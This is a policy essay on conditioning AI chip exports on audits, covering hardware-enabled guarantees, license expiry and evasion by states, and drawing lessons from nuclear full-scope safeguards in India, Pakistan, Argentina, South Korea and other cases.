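Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would do some of the auditor's work in hardware. A secure guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor what the chip does. It could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with a declared workload, or block a workload that broke an agreed rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would destroy the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could limit how many chips a buyer connects together, which would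 directly prevent large training runs.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate assumes the work is funded, and making the devices acceptable to rival governments would presumably take longer. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip.

States may also distrust the design of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their example, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.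 For 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total, the extra cost would rise from $200 million to $400 million, which the buyer could probably afford.

Someone could also sabotage the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices in a large production run were compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance would be over 99% if 5,000 were compromised, but 0.1% if only one was.

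How much a compromised device matters depends on the rule. A state would have to compromise many thousands of devices to train a secret frontier model, and sampling should catch that, but it may need only one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. FlexHEGs might therefore be adequate for limiting training runs long before anyone should rely on them to prevent the theft of weights.

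rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips* recommends giving countries chips in exchange for security features, but excludes China and Russia because they could circumvent the features. That exclusion seems right for now. A smaller state that refuses audits would have fewer engineers who could open a sealed device without setting off its tamper protection, so the features are better suited to the states that depend most on imported chips.

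### When a buyer breaks the terms

If a buyer that rents compute expels the auditor, the provider can end the buyer's access the same day. If the buyer owns its chips, the seller can stop supplying new chips, spare parts, software updates and technical support.

These measures work slowly. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips. If each interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 6% of the chips would have failed per year. At that rate, a buyer with 100,000 chips and no spares would still have about 97,000 after the five months it takes to repeat Grok 4's training, and about 83,000 after three years. The buyer's installed software would also keep working.

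Expiring licenses, like the signed approvals that Belfield describes, would work faster. The table shows how much computing a buyer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do if it broke the terms just after a renewal.

| License length | Operations before the chips stop | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 21% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 62% |
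| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.5 times |

A 30-day license would stop most frontier training runs, but an honest hospital or bank using the same data center would depend on the supplier's goodwill for renewal every month. A license that expired after a set number of operations, rather than days, would be more precise, and the buyer couldn't extend it by resetting a clock.

The law is far from requiring this. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act says it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area). BIS could then learn that a chip was in the wrong country but be unable to turn it off. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. IAPS mentions that chips could one day be locked or slowed remotely, once they have the necessary hardware.

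### Chips and models outside any sale

Conditions of sale mostly apply to future chips, and China already has roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. In the version Rehman quotes, the Chip Security Act covers chips when someone exports, reexports or transfers them, so it does not seem to cover installed chips that stay where they are. A seller could require a buyer to declare its old chips before getting new ones, but would have to check whether the declaration was complete.

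American conditions on chip sales don't let an auditor see the chips Huawei makes for Chinese buyers. Compute accounting can show only that the declared chips did nothing forbidden. Even if China let inspectors account for every hour of use of 100,000 imported Nvidia chips, it could still train a secret model on Huawei chips. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factories onward rather than search for hidden data centers, but that requires inspectors at SMIC as well as TSMC.

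Model weights are the hardest thing to track. Anyone with a 10-gigabit line can copy DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes in nine minutes. If a buyer trained a model under audit and then copied it to a server outside the agreement, the model would still run even if the supplier switched off every chip it had sold that buyer.

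## Nuclear supply conditions and states that refused inspection

A country that admits auditors to a data center full of Nvidia chips could still train a secret model on Huawei chips somewhere else. Nuclear suppliers once had the same problem, because they could inspect the reactor they had sold while the buyer made plutonium in another one. They responded by making sales depend on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. This condition, called full-scope safeguards, is the closest historical test of trading compute for audits.

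### From one reactor to a whole country

Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For years, most suppliers asked for safeguards only on the items they exported. According to the United Nations (2005), the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters, still did so in 2005 for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but was discussing whether to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. The NPT already obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, so making them a condition of supply matters mainly for states outside the treaty.

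The US Congress adopted the condition in March 1978. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* bars American firms from exporting reactors, fuel or sensitive technology to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA safeguards all its peaceful nuclear activities, including any it controls abroad. Congress gave existing customers at least 18 months to comply. The president can waive the condition on national security grounds, but Congress has 60 days to object. In return, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978) commits the United States to supplying fuel reliably to states that follow nonproliferation policies. A bargain over chips would need the same two promises, to cut off states that refuse inspection and to keep supplying those that accept it.

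The United States and the Soviet Union organized the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) recounts that the group's first guidelines restrained sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce the material for a bomb. The group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until April 3, 1992, 14 years after the United States did. In the meantime, a buyer that disliked the American terms could look for a supplier with looser ones.

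The 1992 policy also had two exceptions. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) let suppliers send items essential to the safe operation of existing facilities, and exempted existing agreements and contracts. Russia relied on the safety exception to send fuel to India in 2001. China has cited older agreements to justify selling reactors to Pakistan.

### Refusal and what it cost

India got its nuclear technology by making suppliers compete. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's program accepted an invitation to Moscow. Gheorghe describes how Indian officials then kept the Americans unsure of what the Soviets had offered. Britain, France and Canada were also bidding. India refused to put its imports under international safeguards. It produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada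 and extracted it with the help of American reprocessing technology.

Canada then ended its cooperation, and the 1978 law threatened the fuel supply for two American-built reactors at Tarapur. President Carter approved one more shipment in 1980, which the Senate let through by two votes. In 1982 France took over as supplier with American consent. Most of India's later reactors used a heavy-water design that runs on natural uranium, so they did not need enriched fuel from abroad. India tested more weapons in 1998. But it did not have enough natural uranium for its heavy-water reactors, and by 2008 they were running at roughly half capacity.

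In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight, along with its weapons program, closed to inspectors. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the deal added eight. The suppliers had failed for three decades to get all of India's reactors inspected, and they gained these eight by accepting partial inspection. India's uranium shortage probably helped by making a deal urgent. But other governments also learned that a country with a large enough market could eventually get an exception.

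Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978. Pakistan turned to centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. China has since supplied six power reactors and begun building a seventh. Inspectors can visit these reactors but not the ones that make plutonium for Pakistan's weapons, which full-scope safeguards would also cover.

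Around 1979, Argentina also chose suppliers with weaker inspection terms when it bought a power reactor and a heavy water plant. Canada offered both, but only with full-scope safeguards. Argentina instead bought the reactor from West Germany and the plant from Switzerland, which required safeguards only on what they sold, and reportedly paid several hundred million dollars more. The United States had also stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. In 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built its own enrichment plant, and its officials cited the American cut-off as a reason for building it. This supports the objection that a penalty can encourage a state to find substitutes, although Argentine officials had other reasons to want the plant.

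The condition came too late to stop Israel's weapons program. France had supplied the Dimona reactor in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Israel probably had nuclear weapons about a decade before Congress passed the 1978 law. Israel has never joined the NPT or built a nuclear power station.

North Korea accepted inspection for a time. It joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return, but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. They soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It never received the Soviet reactors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection was valuable because it exposed a false declaration, but other governments still had to decide how to respond.

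### Three states that opened everything

Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals, and both rejected the NPT as unequal. Their military governments began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980. After civilians returned to power, in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, the two presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. That December they agreed to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

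West Germany's export policy is a more likely influence on Argentina and Brazil than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope condition, which was adopted four months after they made their decision. West Germany was a major supplier to both countries, and in 1990 it announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts. Both governments also wanted better relations with Washington and easier access to foreign technology. *Market of Doom* (Gheorghe) counts Brazil among the latecomers that faced disciplined suppliers. Supplier discipline probably made refusal harder, but it does not explain why the two countries trusted each other enough to set up the joint agency first.

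South Africa had already built six bombs. The United States stopped sending it nuclear fuel in the 1970s, but South Africa made its own enriched uranium and bought more through brokers. F. W. de Klerk ended the weapons program soon after he became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and he wanted to end South Africa's isolation as apartheid ended. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want its successors to have the bombs. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted inspectors. Sanctions mattered as part of the country's isolation, but the loss of nuclear fuel seems to have mattered much less.

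### Did supplier pressure change decisions?

South Korea offers stronger evidence that nuclear supply conditions can reach states that refuse inspection. In the early 1970s, President Park Chung-hee worried that the United States might abandon him, so he sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. American analysts thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years.

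The United States then pressed all the sellers at once. According to Gheorghe, France agreed to withdraw its offer if someone compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington told Seoul it would stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and end all nuclear trade. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. It had also ratified the NPT in 1975 under pressure from Canada, thereby accepting full inspection.

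Even South Korea's case does not isolate the effect of nuclear supply, because the country also depended on American troops for its defense. South Korean scientists later carried out enrichment experiments that inspectors did not see, because the laboratory was not under safeguards, though it could not produce enough material for a bomb.

Gheorghe also tested the argument on a larger scale. She compiled a record of nuclear trade covering 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, then compared it with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons.

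| Period | Market for nuclear technology | New nuclear-armed states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Competitive | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Regulated | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | Tightly controlled | 1 | 0.4 |

The pattern fits her theory that weapons spread more slowly when the great powers stop suppliers from undercutting one another. But ten cases are very few, and other things changed at the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the states that most wanted a bomb may have built one first.

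The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even civilian nuclear assistance made weapons programs more likely, especially in states that faced military threats. A state that already wants a bomb may seek assistance, so these correlations may overstate the effect of that assistance.

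Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from pursuing nuclear weapons, so counting only the cases in which sanctions were imposed understates their effect. Suppose 20 governments consider a weapons program. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The success rate of imposed sanctions is then one in five, although the threat or use of sanctions stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

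Using data for 1950 to 2000, Miller finds that sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs, but have not stopped programs already under way. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) adds that a credible threat can also stop an existing program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

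If AI works the same way, requiring chip buyers to accept audits would have most of its benefit before any refusal became apparent. A small country planning its first large data center might accept audits from the start, but a state that had already spent years building uninspected data centers would be much harder to persuade. Suppliers would therefore do better to announce the condition early than to wait for a confrontation.

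Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more skeptical, arguing that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or controlled materials. On this view, suppliers can delay a program, but governments must also change a state's reasons for wanting weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks policymakers rely too much on restricting access to technology. His argument is compatible with Miller's, because a state that could build a centrifuge may still decide not to if the sanctions would be too damaging.

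Sanctions also lose force if compliance brings no relief. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller lists cases in which Washington punished governments that had limited their programs:

- Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 war, but severe sanctions continued and the United States invaded in 2003.
- Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government.
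- Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions in 2018.

In June 2025 the United States also bombed Iranian enrichment plants that had been under international inspection. The United States had its own reasons in each case, but a government deciding whether to admit AI auditors could reasonably ask what it would gain by complying.

### The conditions behind the successes

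Pressure worked best when the buyer had no other supplier. South Korea had approached France and Canada, and the United States persuaded both to help block its plans. Argentina found two suppliers with less demanding terms, and Pakistan turned to China. In the late 1960s, when Canada was trying to sell reactors to Romania, the head of its state nuclear company read the proposed terms and asked, "Are we that desperate?!" By the early 1990s, Romania could not get fresh fuel for its research reactors because it had kept inspectors out in the mid-1980s and suppliers were jointly refusing to sell to it.

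The suppliers managed this because the Soviet Union, the main US rival, also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China does not share an interest with the United States in controlling AI chips. It is a rival supplier that may one day have spare chips to sell, and it is a likely target of any audit condition. A state that rejected the terms on Nvidia's chips might then turn to Huawei, much as Pakistan turned to China for reactors.

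Dependence also varied with the technology a state chose. A state whose reactors need enriched uranium depends on the few countries that can enrich it, whereas India and Argentina could use natural uranium in heavy-water reactors. Developers who adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips are making a similar choice. They may accept worse performance to get a supplier that the United States cannot cut off.

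A state that accepted nuclear inspection knew that the IAEA would carry it out. The agency had existed for 21 years when Congress adopted its condition on nuclear supply, and both superpowers had helped create it. Similar agencies have been proposed for AI, but none has been created. A supplier that demanded outside audits in 2026 would therefore have to send its own officials or build an inspectorate first.

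Equal terms seem to have been helpful but not essential. The American law exempts recognized nuclear-weapon states, and India rejected safeguards as a way for states with nuclear weapons to keep down those without them. Yet about 180 states have accepted inspection of all their nuclear material on these unequal terms. Most had no weapons program to give up, and many wanted assurance about their neighbors. Equality probably mattered most to Argentina and Brazil, which resisted outside pressure for years and accepted international inspection only once they were also inspecting each other.

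### How AI chips differ from nuclear material

Chip suppliers have a large advantage over nuclear suppliers because so few firms can make what they sell. The centrifuge Kemp describes uses technology that many countries mastered long ago, but a state without a chip industry can't copy an Nvidia chip the way Pakistan copied a centrifuge. If the only things that mattered were the small number of sellers and buyers' dependence on them, conditions on chip sales should work better than conditions on reactor sales did.

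The bargain is harder to strike when the buyers are private companies. Nuclear buyers were usually governments or utilities they controlled, so the government that wanted the reactor could also open its other sites to inspection. Companies buy most AI chips, and a company like Alibaba cannot offer access to the Chinese military's data centers. A full-scope condition would require Beijing to open those data centers to inspection so that Alibaba could buy chips, and Beijing has already blocked most of the H200s it could have imported without such inspection.

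Military AI poses a further difficulty for compute suppliers. Both the American law and the 1992 policy refer to "peaceful" nuclear activities, which include nearly all nuclear activities in most states because NPT members without nuclear weapons have promised not to build any. No treaty bans military AI, so compute suppliers would have to either exempt it from audit, and miss the projects that may worry them most, or ask for more than nuclear suppliers did.

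A typical power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a cut-off affects its owner fairly soon, whereas it affects the owner of a data center only as the chips there fall behind newer ones. But chips lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. Uninspected chips bought in 2026 will matter much less by the early 2030s. Model weights could in principle last as long as plutonium, though newer models may soon make them less valuable.

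Renting compute has no real nuclear counterpart, because plutonium cannot be made remotely. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia, leaving inspectors in China with nothing to examine. The American nuclear law is still a useful precedent, because it covers activities that a state controls outside its territory. An AI version could require a buyer's government to declare the compute its firms rent abroad. Cloud providers could then check the declaration against their billing records and cut off any customer missing from it.

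The deepest difference is that nobody has agreed what to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors look for losses with a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Plutonium accounting is inexact. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. Chips are easier to count because each is a separate object.

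But 8 kilograms of plutonium means much the same thing from one decade to the next, whereas a given number of chips does not. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need far fewer three years later in the same amount of time:

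100,000 ÷ 2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 4,400 chips

An agreement that exempted clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips would cover the first run but not the second, even if every buyer told the truth. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem, because advances in physics have not reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb to a few grams.
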